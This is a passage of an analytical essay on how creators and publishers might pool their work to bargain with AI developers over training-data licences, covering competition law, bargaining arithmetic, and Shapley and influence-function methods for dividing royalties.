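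The European Commission's 2022 guidelines extend this to solo self-employed people, who have no employment contract and rely mainly on their own labour. They may bargain together over working conditions if they earn at least half their work income from one client, work alongside a client's employees, or find work through a digital labour platform. The Commission also promises not to act against other solo self-employed people who bargain with a company that has at least ten staff or annual turnover above €2 million, which would include any large AI developer. The radiologists could probably bargain together in Europe as contractors.

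A novelist with a backlist is in a less certain position. The guidelines exclude people who only earn income from an asset, and licensing a book she wrote in 2009 looks more like renting out a flat than doing a job. But under the guidelines the Commission also tolerates joint bargaining by authors and performers under national rules that implement the 2019 copyright directive, which entitles them to fair pay. The guidelines bind the Commission but not a judge hearing a private lawsuit.

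### News bargaining laws and a safe harbour

Some countries have changed competition law for news publishers. Australia's 2021 code lets publishers negotiate jointly with platforms. If talks with a government-designated platform fail, an arbitrator picks one side's final offer. The government never designated a platform, because Google and Meta signed deals, reportedly worth more than A$200 million a year, to avoid it. In 2024 Meta said it would not renew its deals. Canada passed a similar law in 2023. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, and Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada.

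Joint bargaining is most valuable when the buyer has to make a deal, and Meta could refuse to. The laws were also written for links and excerpts, not for AI training. An AI developer that has already trained on a newspaper's archive has even less reason to negotiate, though it may still need new articles.

Szpunar's opinion assumes that publishers can bargain with companies like Google. Schrepel (2026) writes in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that this is the central one of 34 premises about the market, and that no competition authority has found it to be true. Penske's complaint that it can't refuse Google without losing search traffic suggests that the assumption is questionable.

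Since 2021, Australia has also let businesses with a turnover below A$10 million bargain as a group once they file a short notice. But they may not organise a boycott, so the 200 illustrators could ask for A$80 together but could not agree to refuse to sell for less.

The US Congress has let farmers sell their crops through cooperatives since 1922, which is a fair precedent for the antitrust safe harbour that Vincent and colleagues want. But Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a bill that would let news publishers negotiate jointly with platforms.

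The paper also mentions a route through the states. Under a 1943 Supreme Court ruling about California raisins, federal antitrust law does not forbid a restriction that a state itself imposes, and later rulings require the state to supervise it. Massachusetts voters used this doctrine in 2024 to let ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively even though they are contractors. A state could try the same for annotators. Doing this for copyright licences would be harder, because federal law overrides state rules that interfere with copyright. In 2022 a judge blocked a Maryland law that required publishers to license e-books to libraries on reasonable terms.

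A safe harbour would remove the risk of a cartel case, but it wouldn't give contributors the right to withhold their work. If American courts follow Judge Alsup, authors who could lawfully bargain together would have little to sell except unpublished books.

### Where each route is on firm ground

Union bargaining by employees has the most secure legal basis in all three jurisdictions, but it can bind only the employer. Collecting societies are legally safest in the EU, where the law provides for them and copyright owners can opt out of text and data mining. In the United States, individual licensing depends on unsettled fair use law unless the owner controls access to the work. Data cooperatives have a legal form in the EU, but none of the three jurisdictions clearly allows them to set prices.

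| Route | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | Firm for unpublished or restricted material; unsettled for published works that the developer bought | Firm if the owner has opted out or restricted access | Firm against training in Britain; weak against models trained abroad |
| Collecting society | Lawful if members can also license directly; ASCAP's decree excludes training | Firm, under the 2014 directive | Firm for members' works; the same weakness abroad |
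| Union bargaining | Firm for employees; freelancers risk a price-fixing case | Firm for employees; tolerated for many solo self-employed people | Firm for employees; doubtful for freelancers |
| Data cooperative | Doubtful without a safe harbour | Recognised in law, but members must each consent to the use of personal data | Members have data protection rights, but no special law for cooperatives |

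## How much pooling raises the price

If the law lets 1,000 publishers jointly refuse to license their work, the price they can get depends on how much worse the developer's model would be without that work and on what the developer could do instead of paying.

### Marginal value and outside options

Write V(S) for what a model trained on a set of works S is worth to its developer, and N for everything the developer might train on. The marginal value of a group G is what the model would lose if the group withdrew and everyone else stayed:

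marginal value of G = V(N) − V(N without G)

The group can be one novelist or 100,000.

If the developer respects the group's refusal, the developer's outside option is V(N without G), the value of a model trained on everything else. The group's outside option, d, is the income it keeps only by refusing. For most owners d is close to zero, because a non-exclusive licence leaves them free to sell to others. It is larger for a newspaper that expects a chatbot to take some of its subscribers.

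In the mathematician John Nash's 1950 model of bargaining, two equally strong sides split whatever they gain by agreeing. The group gets its outside option plus half the gain:

fee = d + ½ × [V(N) − V(N without G) − d]

If an archive adds 10 to the value of a model and the licence would cost the newspaper 4 in lost subscriptions, the deal creates a gain of 6. An equal split of that gain makes the fee 4 + 3 = 7. If the licence would cost the newspaper nothing, the fee is 5, or half the archive's marginal value. Real negotiators seldom split the gain equally, and a newspaper that needs cash by the end of the quarter will probably take less.

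The law affects what each side can expect without a deal. Suppose the developer can train without permission, and both sides expect a court to award the group damages of 4. Without a deal, the developer pays 4 plus its legal costs, and the group collects 4 minus its own. If the two legal bills are equal, the formula gives a fee of 4, however valuable the works are. A group whose withdrawal would cost the developer 100 could therefore get 50 from a developer that needs permission and 4 from one that doesn't. If the group has no legal claim, it gets nothing from a developer that doesn't need permission.

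### A thousand equal catalogues

Suppose instead that each of the 1,000 publishers owns one catalogue, that all the catalogues are equally useful, and that the developer needs permission. Suppose also that the model's value, V(n), rises with ln(1 + n), where n is the number of catalogues in the training data. The logarithm gives diminishing returns, so the tenth catalogue adds more than the hundredth. Scaling the curve so that all 1,000 are worth 100 gives V(n) = 14.47 × ln(1 + n).

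The model loses 0.014 if one publisher withdraws. It loses only 10 if half of them withdraw, because it can learn most of the same things from the other half. The table shows the fee under an equal split for pools of different sizes, assuming the developer has the catalogues outside the pool.

| Catalogues in the pool | Loss if the pool refuses | Pool's fee | Fee per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
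| 500 | 10 | 5 | 0.010 |
| 900 | 33 | 17 | 0.018 |
| 990 | 65 | 33 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 0.050 |

If all 1,000 publishers negotiate separately, and each knows the developer will have the other 999 catalogues, they earn about 7 in total. The full pool earns 50, roughly seven times as much. A pool of half the publishers raises its members' income by only about 40%. Most of the gain comes from the last publishers to join, and the final ten add more to the pool's fee than the first 900.

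The share of the market a pool covers therefore matters more than the pool's size. On the same kind of curve, a pool of 10,000 catalogues in a market of 100,000 could threaten a loss of less than 1, while a pool of all 1,000 catalogues in a smaller market could threaten a loss of 100. Vana's pool had this problem because it held the records of only a tiny fraction of Reddit's users.

Pooling matters even more once contracts cost money. Suppose each side spends 0.01 on negotiating a licence. A single catalogue adds 0.014 to the model, less than the 0.02 the two sides would spend between them, so they make no deal. The publishers' income from licensing separately falls from 7 to zero, while the full pool pays for only one negotiation, which barely reduces its income.

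### Breaking ranks

While the pool refuses to sell, the developer has nothing to train on. If one publisher sells alone, her catalogue raises the model's value from 0 to 10. Her half of that is 5, a hundred times the 0.05 she would have received from the pool's fee.

The second defector would get about 3 and the tenth about 0.7. The price stays above 0.05 until roughly 144 publishers have sold.

The developer could avoid those prices by offering 0.06 to each of the first 100 publishers to sign, slightly more than they expect from the pool. That costs it 6. The remaining 900 can then threaten a loss of only 33, so their fee drops to 17, and the developer gets all 1,000 catalogues for 23 instead of 50. The publishers who stay in the pool get 0.018 each. A publisher who suspects that others will take the offer therefore has a strong incentive to take it first.

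This temptation lasts only as long as the refusal. Once the pool has signed, a publisher who stayed outside gets 0.007 for her catalogue, less than she would have got inside. A pool therefore needs a way to keep its members through the few months of refusal, such as the musicians' union's threat of expulsion.

A licensing pool can't easily copy that. The Supreme Court accepted the music societies' blanket licences partly because songwriters could still license their songs directly, and the developer in the example uses that same freedom to make separate deals with the first 100. The RSL Collective lets its members opt out of a licence with any particular company, which probably helps it under competition law but weakens its position in a long standoff.

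Buyers can also settle separately, as Decca did when it signed with the musicians before its main rivals. An AI developer that signs first might gain a similar lead over its competitors if the pool has something they can't get.

### Free and synthetic substitutes

Suppose the developer also has free material as useful as 200 of the catalogues, perhaps from public-domain books and openly licensed textbooks. If the pool refuses, the developer falls back on a model worth 77 instead of nothing. The developer therefore loses about 26 from a refusal, down from 100, and the pool's fee falls from 50 to 13. Free data equal to a fifth of the pool's catalogues cuts its income by about three quarters, and even 50 catalogues' worth would cut it by more than half.

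This is the arithmetic behind Vincent's worry about researchers who release free textbooks while writers are negotiating.

A developer may be able to substitute synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written, for the works in a pool. If it trained an older model on the publishers' catalogues before they formed the pool, that model can write new training text. Some of what the publishers are trying to withhold is then available in another form, and they can't take it back. The quality of the substitute presumably varies a lot. A model can write endless arithmetic exercises with answers that a program can check, but it can't report on yesterday's council meeting.

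Substitutes also make a pool easier to hold together, because they reduce the gain from leaving along with the gain from staying. If the developer already has the free material, it would pay the first defector about 0.036, which is less than three times the 0.013 a loyal member gets. Without the free material, the first defector would get a hundred times as much as a loyal member.

### Where the curve may be wrong

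The logarithm is an assumption, and a poor one for small amounts of data. It implies that a model trained on a single catalogue has a tenth of the value of a model trained on a thousand, but such a model could barely write a paragraph. If the true curve is almost flat at first, the first publisher to defect earns almost nothing, and the developer has to recruit a few hundred publishers before any of their catalogues is worth much. Pools would then be harder to break up than the example suggests. Experiments that remove data from training can test the shape of the curve, although they usually measure test scores, not revenue.

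Specialist material breaks the assumption that all catalogues are alike. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 hold nearly everything in print on diseases of sheep, and the ability to answer vets' questions accounts for 2 of the model's value of 100. On the curve, those 20 publishers could threaten a loss of 0.29, but they could actually threaten about 2, for a fee of 1, or 0.05 each. That is as much as each member of the full pool earns, and 20 publishers are easier to organise than 1,000. For the same reason, a patients' association for a rare disease has better prospects than a general cooperative of phone users.

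The curve also has no dates on it. A developer can go on using a 2019 news archive for years after the publisher cuts it off, but it can't have copied next month's articles, so a pool of news publishers gets a new threat every day. (Much of the value of fresh news lies in retrieval, though, where publishers have a stronger position anyway.)

Finally, the example has only one developer. With several, a developer whose model became slightly worse might lose a large share of its customers, if they all switch to the best model available. A pool that refused one developer and licensed its rival could then do far more damage than the curve implies. If it refused all developers equally, their ranking would not change, so the refusal might matter little to each of them.

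### When other people's data gives yours away

The price of personal data can collapse even with only two sellers. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues argue in *Too Much Data* (2022) that a person who shares her data also reveals information about others, who then have less reason to protect their own.

Their example has two users whose characteristics are almost perfectly correlated. An online platform values what it learns about each of them at 1. The first user values his privacy at ½, so he would sell. But his data also tells the platform nearly everything about the second user, who then has little privacy left to protect and will sell for almost nothing. Once she sells, her data reveals nearly everything about him, so he can't charge much either, and the platform gets both sets of data for roughly zero.

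Whether this does harm depends on how much she values her privacy. If she values it at 1, sharing is still efficient and the platform keeps the gains. If she values it at 3, the platform gains 2 and the users together lose 3.5, but the trade still goes ahead.

If the two bargained as a pool, both results would change. In the first case their joint privacy cost is 1.5 and the data is worth 2, so splitting the gain equally with the platform gives them 1.75 instead of nothing. In the second case they would refuse any price the platform would pay, which is the right outcome. Pooling only works if neither can sell alone, but European data protection law lets each person consent for herself. If 4,000 of the diabetes cooperative's 5,000 members license their readings, the 1,000 who refuse keep their own records private, but the licensed readings still reveal most of what those records would have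 shown about people like them.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which an intermediary transforms each person's data before sharing it, to remove what it reveals about other people. They also find that competition between platforms doesn't fix the problem and can make it worse.

Their model is about privacy, and a novel doesn't reveal another novelist's private information. But the price falls for a similar reason in both cases. By the time the developer reaches the thousandth catalogue, its AI model has already learned most of what that catalogue contains from the other 999.

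### One book and all the books

Meta used the low marginal value of a single work as a defence against Kadrey and the other authors. In March 2025 it asked the court to rule that its training was fair use (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Meta seeks summary judgment that Meta engaged in fair use*, 2025). According to press reports, Meta said in the filing that a single book changed its model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, which it considered no different from noise. In its reply brief the following month, Meta (2025) called the contribution of any individual book "infinitesimally small" and concluded that no market for licensing the authors' books could form.

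The figure is believable and roughly matches the example, where one of the 1,000 catalogues accounts for 0.014% of the model's value. But it applies to an author who bargains alone. In the example, the 1,000 marginal values add up to about 14, while the catalogues together are worth 100. Multiplying one book's effect by the number of books doesn't give their combined effect, and the error can be very large.

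Meta's own staff put a much higher value on books in bulk. *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the order in which Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta, quotes employees who thought books were the best resource available and wanted them as soon as possible. Books are long, consistent and mostly well written, so they help a model handle long passages of text. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Spread over the 196,640 pirated books in the Pile, that would be about $500 a book, a tenth of what Microsoft paid HarperCollins per book.

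### Several pools at once

The publishers in the example can substitute for one another. If they form two rival pools of 500, the developer loses only 10 when one pool refuses to license, because it will still have the other. The two pools earn 5 each, or 10 in total, whereas a single pool would have earned 50.

Pools whose material the developer needs in combination have the opposite problem. In the Kadrey case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted a Meta witness's observation that a model trained only on social media posts would be bad at writing source code. Suppose a developer needs both a pool of prose and a pool of code, and a model trained on either alone is worthless to it. Each pool can then destroy the model's full value of 100 by withholding its material, so each can ask for 50. Those two payments would take everything the model is worth and leave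 nothing to pay for chips. With three such pools, the demands come to 150, which is more than the model is worth, so there is no deal.

The French economist Augustin Cournot analysed this in 1838 using copper and zinc, both of which brass makers need. Similarly, suppose 100 AI start-ups want a complete set of training data, and the most each would pay ranges evenly from nothing to €100,000.

| Pools that each set their own price | Price per pool | Price of the full set | Start-ups that buy | Pools' total income |
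|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €50,000 | €50,000 | 50 | €2.5 million |
| 2 | €33,300 | €66,700 | 33 | €2.2 million |
| 10 | €9,100 | €90,900 | 9 | €0.8 million |

With ten pools, the start-ups pay more and the pools earn less, because each pool raises its price without counting the customers it drives away from the other nine.

Music is the most likely place for separate licence fees to add up, because a developer needs rights to both compositions and recordings. If the record labels asked for 45% on top of GEMA's 30%, the developer of a music generator would owe two groups of owners 75% of the generator's net income. Session musicians also want a payment.

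This complicates the aim of Vincent and colleagues, who want "multiple sites of durable market power" in place of a few dominant AI companies. They mention in a footnote that collective action by labour could create unhealthy cartel conditions. But ten moderately strong pools could do more damage than one strong pool if developers need something from each of them. Merging those ten would lower the total price and raise the members' income. Merging rival pools of similar newspapers would raise the price, so a competition authority would need to know whether developers need data from all the merging pools or could choose between them. A levy avoids this problem by charging developers once, though somebody still has to divide the money.

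### How real negotiations turned out

Meta's attempt to license books shows what happens without a pool. It approached several major publishers in 2022 and early 2023 and found that individual authors held most of the rights. No organisation licensed those rights collectively. Some publishers apparently ignored Meta, and only one proposed a price. Meta later told the court that the publishers had too few titles to be useful and wanted unrealistic sums.

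Meanwhile Meta had downloaded LibGen, a large pirate library, to see whether books were worth licensing. In spring 2023, after the question went up to Mark Zuckerberg, it decided to train on the pirated copies. It dropped the licensing talks once it confirmed that LibGen contained most of the works certain publishers were offering. In the formula, Meta's outside option changed from a model without those books to a model with them and some legal risk. After that, a larger pool of publishers would have had little to threaten Meta with except a lawsuit.

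Chhabria found it hard to believe that a market couldn't develop. He reasoned that if developers had to get permission, publishers would collect the rights from their authors and license large numbers of books at once. The example supports him on books, because pooling replaces many negotiations that aren't worth holding with one that is. Meta answered that books are a small part of what it needs, and that licensing enough text for a model like Llama 3 would take tens of thousands of agreements and years or even decades. That is a fair point about the open web, but it doesn't justify leaving out the owners who can be reached.

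Meta's explanation of why news is different fits the theory better than its argument about books. A large news publisher owns its articles, so a developer can buy decades of factual text and timely new material in one contract. Reddit can likewise supply a huge volume of conversation by itself. Meta's internal plans called licensing a "surgical lever" for small amounts of necessary data that it couldn't get any other way. Its economist noted that developers sometimes pay for access to material nobody owns, such as a curated collection of court opinions. Less than a year after the brief, Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year.

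There are also few buyers. Jia and colleagues counted 73 publicly disclosed data deals, and OpenAI was a buyer in 24 of them. In 57 of the deals the parties disclosed no amount, so the next seller can't easily find out what the last one got. Neither fact appears in the formula, but both suggest that the developer often takes more than half. A pool might get sellers a larger share just by hiring one good, experienced negotiator.

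Pools with nearly complete coverage have had mixed results. The musicians of 1942 won their fee. The Writers Guild, negotiating with studios that already own the scripts, won only notice and a discussion of training licences. APRA AMCOS says no major AI platform has asked for a licence in Australia.

The largest payment to a group of authors was Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. The authors bargained as a pool over the damages a court might award for piracy. The payment had little to do with marginal value, since removing any one of the books would hardly have affected Claude.

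Denmark's publishers have kept almost everyone in one group, as the example recommends, but OpenAI has still paid them nothing. If the Danish courts decide that OpenAI needed permission, the publishers will be bargaining over something like the loss in the table's last row, at least for the part of a model's value that depends on Danish news. If the courts decide otherwise, the publishers can still withhold new articles by putting them behind a paywall.

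## Whether payments can follow each work's influence

A pool that wins a fee has to divide it, and its members will want shares that reflect how much their works contributed to the model. Attribution methods are meant to estimate this, either for the whole model or for a single output. If these methods worked, a songwriter would earn more whenever an AI service produced songs that drew on hers, much as she earns more when radio stations play her songs. But people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a contribution, and the most direct way to measure one is to retrain the model without the work, which costs too much to do for every song.

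### What counts as a contribution

Leave-one-out retraining takes the question literally. The developer trains a second model on everything except one work, then checks how much less likely that model is to produce the same output. Let V(S) now stand for the score that a model trained on the works in S gives to a particular generated song, usually the logarithm of the probability of producing it. If N is the set of all the works, then:

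leave-one-out value of work i = V(N) − V(N without i)

This is the marginal value from the bargaining example, applied to one song instead of the whole model, and it has the same problem with works that resemble each other.

Suppose a model trains on three songs. A and B are near-duplicates, and C is unlike either. Training on A, B or both adds 6 to the model's score, and training on C adds 4, so all three together add 10. Removing only A or only B leaves the score unchanged, because the model learns the same things from the other. Removing C lowers it by 4. Under leave-one-out, which bases each song's payment on how much the score drops when that song alone is removed, A and B earn nothing and C earns 4, even though removing both A and B would lower the score by 6.

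The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different answer in 1953. Imagine that the works join the training set one at a time, and credit each with what it adds when it arrives. Then average over every possible order of arrival. For n works, the Shapley value of work i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S with i) − V(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of works that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of works in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the works in S come before i.

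Three songs can arrive in six orders. A arrives before B in three of them and adds 6 each time. In the other three, B has already arrived, so A adds nothing. A's average is therefore 3, and so is B's. C always adds 4. The payments are 3, 3 and 4, which add up to the full 10.

Shapley proved that only his rule has all four of these properties. The shares add up to the total, works that contribute equally get equal shares, a work that never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares for two outputs can be added. The last property suits royalties because a month's payment is then the sum of the payments for each song.

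Shapley's answer may not be fair, though. If B is an imitation of A, the writer of A may think she deserves all 6. The formula uses only what each song adds to the score, so it treats the original and the imitation alike.

### Sharing revenue by Shapley value

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed a royalty scheme based on the Shapley value in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*. Each owner's share of the revenue from an output is their Shapley value divided by the sum of all owners' values, with negative values counted as zero.

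Researchers tested one way of dividing payments by fine-tuning an image model on every combination of paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. The largest share generally went to the artist whose style the image resembled. They also fine-tuned a language model with 410 million parameters on five collections of text. For a medical abstract, a collection of medical abstracts earned the most, and the proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative value because the model did better without them.

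The scheme needs a model for every combination of owners, which means 8 models for three owners, 32 for five and more than a million for twenty. Wang and colleagues expect it to work best with a handful of owners, each with enough material to make a visible difference. That could fit the major record labels but not Stim's 100,000 members.

The developer also deserves a share, since the works generate nothing until someone trains a model on them. One option in the paper is to treat the developer as another player, without whom every combination of works is worth zero. In the three-song example, the developer would get 6 of the 10 and the songs would share the other 4.

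The shares are ratios, so they always add up to one, even when no owner contributed much. The researchers fine-tuned a model on logos from Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google, then asked it for a Coca-Cola logo, and the four brands got roughly equal shares. The researchers consider this sensible because it favours nobody. But the service would be paying four companies for a logo that has little to do with any of them. It might do better to put that money into a general fund.

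### Estimating influence without retraining

Most attribution methods try to predict what retraining would show without doing it. Influence functions, the best-known approach, rely on gradients. A training example's gradient describes which way the model's parameters would have to move to change its error on that example. The developer can make the same calculation for a generated song and compare the two:

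influence of work i on the song = − g(song) × H⁻¹ × g(i)

Here g(song) is the direction of parameter change that makes the model more likely to produce the song, and g(i) is the direction that increases its error on work i. The minus sign is there because training on work i pushes the parameters in the direction opposite to g(i). H, the Hessian, measures how the training error curves as the parameters change, and its inverse corrects for some parameters moving more easily than others. A work scores highly if training on it pushed the parameters towards producing the song.

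The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. Even a small music model with 400 million parameters would need 160 quadrillion entries, so nobody calculates the whole table. TRAK, a popular shortcut, uses random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. LoGra compresses the gradients with less computation, one layer of the model at a time. Both can work with a finished model, although the developer still has to compute a gradient for every item in the training set. Because both estimate the effect of removing works, payments based on them would tend to be too low for songs like A and B, even if the estimates were very accurate.

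In-run data Shapley also avoids retraining. It approximates each example's contribution at every training step and adds up these estimates, as *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) summarises it. The developer has to set up the measurement before training begins, and the results apply to that particular run.

Similarity search uses a separate program to turn every recording into a list of numbers, then ranks the training songs by how close their lists are to the generated song's. It doesn't use the model's parameters, so anyone with a copy of the songs can do it. This makes it attractive to song owners who can't see inside the model.

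But resemblance is a poor guide to influence. *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023, revised December 2025) compared three similarity measures with the results of actually retraining a model on pop songs. The correlations were between 0.01 and 0.07, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one. The measures identified the few most influential songs but missed other influential ones that sounded nothing like the output. Removing some of those from the training data made the model noticeably less likely to produce that output. Some songs that sounded similar had a negative influence.

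Similarity search is still useful for detecting copying. GEMA beat Suno in court by showing that Suno's outputs resembled particular songs, and for that purpose it doesn't matter how the resemblance arose.

Sureel, the start-up whose technology Stim has approved, builds attribution into training. According to *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*, its software learns "static attribution vectors" while the model trains, and a patent describes how these help calculate each work's percentage of influence on an output. Sureel markets this as "AI DNA", which it says breaks a work into its component parts and traces how a model uses them. It doesn't seem to have published a comparison with actual retraining, so outsiders can't compare its accuracy with that of TRAK and LoGra.

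### How accurate the estimates are

Researchers usually test a method by retraining a model many times on random parts of its training data. They use the method's influence scores to predict which versions will do worse on a given output, then measure how closely the predictions correlate with the actual results.

Deng and colleagues ran this test on two models that generate musical notes rather than sound. One had trained on 5,000 piano pieces, and the other they had fine-tuned on 28,000 pop pieces. TRAK's correlations were 0.30 and 0.37, and LoGra's were 0.35 and 0.41. Deng and colleagues conclude that royalties based on influence are feasible. These correlations are much better than chance, but even the highest, 0.41, accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the rankings.

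Royalties add up over thousands of outputs, so random errors would partly cancel out, but consistent errors would not. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with *Computational Copyright*, looked for consistent errors by testing the size of the scores as well as their order. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, an open music generator, on the catalogues of 22 artists, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time.

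Two attribution methods, D-TRAK and EK-FAC, ranked the artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly 1,000. For six artists, EK-FAC's scores tended to fall when the artist's real contribution rose. The only catalogue that D-TRAK ever measured precisely enough to justify paying mainly by royalty was a classical one with 31 tracks. EK-FAC gave the pool's classical artist scores of the opposite sign.

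The paper also derives a contract that accounts for this uncertainty. The artist receives a fixed fee plus a royalty, whose rate is the accuracy of the measurement divided by her aversion to unpredictable income. With perfect measurement, the royalty for an artist with a risk aversion of 2 would be 50% of the revenue that the method credits to her. At the accuracy of a typical catalogue in the test, the rate drops to about 2%. The researchers estimate that closing half the gap between today's methods and perfect ones would require a signal 25 to 40 times stronger relative to the noise. A second test, on 100 pop artists with a model that writes musical notes, led to the same conclusion.

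Their model also implies that a developer interested only in profit would offer a fixed fee however well it could measure each work's influence, because artists would need extra pay to accept the risk of royalties. Royalties make sense only if someone, such as a regulator or a collecting society, also values matching pay to contribution.

Some consistent errors come from works that score highly whatever the model generates. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, measured this effect in four music models with 0.4 to 3.3 billion parameters. It accounted for some of the variation in scores under every method they tried, between 1% and 4% for versions of TRAK and as much as 65% for a simpler method.

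When the researchers removed the 10% of training clips with the highest scores of this kind and retrained the model, all of its earlier outputs became less likely than when they removed a random 10%. Such recordings seem to help the model make music in general. The parties to a contract would decide whether the recordings' owners receive a small amount from every song sold or a single payment for training.

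In other cases the scores are useless. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, tested a model that generates audio in stages. At one stage, TRAK's scores for any two outputs had an average correlation of 0.99, so royalties based on them would have gone to the same tracks whatever customers generated. Checking for this takes little computation and no retraining, so a collecting society could reasonably insist on it before accepting any method.

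Repetition causes similar problems in language models. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 4 billion parameters invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each one from. When a fact appeared in only one document, TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. When a fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. An ordinary keyword search did better than most of the influence methods, though the invented names made the documents easy to find that way.

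The same experiment gives a reason for optimism. The evidence for a fact usually lay in a few words of a document, and the standard methods diluted it by averaging over the whole text. When the researchers changed how they calculated the gradients and counted only the highest-scoring words, the methods found 35 to 72 percentage points more of the right documents. *MAGIC* (2025), whose full title describes its attribution for deep learning as "near-optimal", differentiates through the training run itself, so only someone who can repeat that run can use it.

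These experiments don't settle how the methods would perform on a frontier model, because most removed data only from fine-tuning and the models had at most a few billion parameters. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) is about large language models, but its retraining test uses GPT-2, a model from 2019. *Under the Influence* (2026) objects that tests on pretraining data don't check whether the high-scoring documents have anything to do with the behaviour in question. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched the effect of filtering the data.

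Nobody can yet say with much confidence how much a newspaper's articles in a pretraining set contributed to a given answer. Payment by influence is better suited to a specialist dataset that a developer buys for fine-tuning, because the developer can afford to train with and without it.

### From scores to payments

Even perfect influence scores would not settle how to divide the money. Deng and colleagues call their scheme Generative Content ID, after the YouTube system that finds copyrighted music in people's videos and passes the advertising money to its owners. An AI music service would pool its revenue, estimate how much each training song influenced each generated one, and weight those estimates by how often people played the generated song.

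One simulation applied several payout rules to the same influence scores for 500 generated songs and 28,000 training pieces. If only the most influential piece were paid for each song, the top 1% of pieces would collect 60% of the money. If the 500 most influential pieces shared the payment equally, the top 1% would collect 2.6%. If those 500 pieces received smaller shares the lower they ranked, the top 1% would collect 10.8%.

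Owners can also manipulate the scores. Suppose the owner of song A uploads eight more copies of it under other names. The Shapley formula now divides the 6 points among ten near-identical songs, so she gets 5.4 and the owner of B gets 0.6, instead of 3 each. C still gets 4, because it has no substitutes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could manipulate their scheme with copies, or by padding a catalogue with AI-generated images. Counting each owner only once helps, but she could still register the copies through a friend. Training on many copies also makes the model more likely to memorise the song, so the copies might have some real influence.

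Leave-one-out can be gamed in a different way, by combining songs under one owner. If a label that owns A buys B, and the developer measures influence by catalogue, removing both songs lowers the model's performance by 6. The label's score therefore rises from 0 to 6, even though the music is the same. Under the Shapley rule, the label would gain only the 3 that B already earned.

Zhang and colleagues point out that artists who report their own scores benefit from smoothing them, because they prefer a steadier income with the same average. The paper shows that no contract combining a fixed fee with a royalty can discourage this, so someone other than the artist has to measure the scores.

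### Who holds the meter

The developer is the obvious candidate to calculate the scores, since it has the model, the training data and the computers. But it also owes the money. If two methods rank artists equally well but their scores differ a thousandfold in size, the developer can choose between them, and an artist outside the company can't repeat the calculation. Deng and colleagues therefore want regulators to require access to the models.

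An independent company could do the job instead. Sureel was one until recently, but on 10 June 2026 Warner Music Group (2026) announced an agreement to buy it. ArtistDirect's *Warner Music Group Acquires AI Attribution Startup Sureel AI* (2026) reports that the price is undisclosed and that Sureel will keep operating as an independent platform. In July Sureel signed up Symphonic, a distributor for independent artists and labels, which suggests that some of Warner's competitors are comfortable with the arrangement.

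Warner's ownership is still a conflict of interest. Suppose an AI service earns €100,000 from songs that Sureel traces partly to Warner's songwriters and partly to independent ones. Each percentage point that Sureel moves from one group to the other shifts €1,000 between them. The split could favour Warner without anyone cheating, because engineers make many defensible choices when they design a method, and Warner would have little reason to question the ones that favoured its catalogue. An outside audit that checked Sureel's results against real retraining would help, as would a society's right to change providers. But the provider's software has to run during training, so an AI company that wanted to switch might have to train its model again.

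That dependence on training also means that Sureel can't measure influence in models trained without it. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* points out that Stim's licence doesn't help artists who want services such as Suno and Udio to pay for those models. Suno has since replaced its original model, so it could have built a way to measure influence into the new one. For other existing models, a developer that kept its training data could run TRAK or LoGra, but copyright owners outside the company would have to rely on similarity.

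Kim, Kim and colleagues, most of whom work at the music AI company Neutune, consider influence estimates too unreliable for royalties. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), they propose recording a generator's inputs, which is easier. Users of their generator supply reference recordings with known owners instead of text prompts, and the system logs which ones it used for each instrument. When the researchers swapped one reference for another, the generated part took on the sound of the new recording, but its harmony still followed the accompaniment.

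Paying the owners of recordings that customers choose as references gives a collecting society something to count, like plays on the radio. But the thousands of other works in the training set would need a separate payment. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) similarly notes that input records and output checks don't give a complete account of how training data influenced a song.

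### Rules that need no attribution

Musicians' pay has long relied on rough measures, such as collecting societies' samples and the German levy on phones. On this view, attribution doesn't have to be accurate as long as it is cheap, hard to manipulate and acceptable to most of the people paid through it.

Even exact counts of use don't determine how to divide the money, as music streaming shows. Spotify knows exactly which songs each subscriber plays, but it pools the subscriptions and pays each track according to its share of all streams. Most of the money from a subscriber who listens only to one jazz trio therefore goes to other artists. Deezer and SoundCloud have used another workable system, which sends each subscriber's money to the artists she listens to.

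However, a society gets closer to the true number of plays by sampling more bars, while a developer that spends more on computing only gets a better estimate of what the model would lose without song A. That estimate doesn't help the developer decide whether A and B deserve nothing or 3 each.

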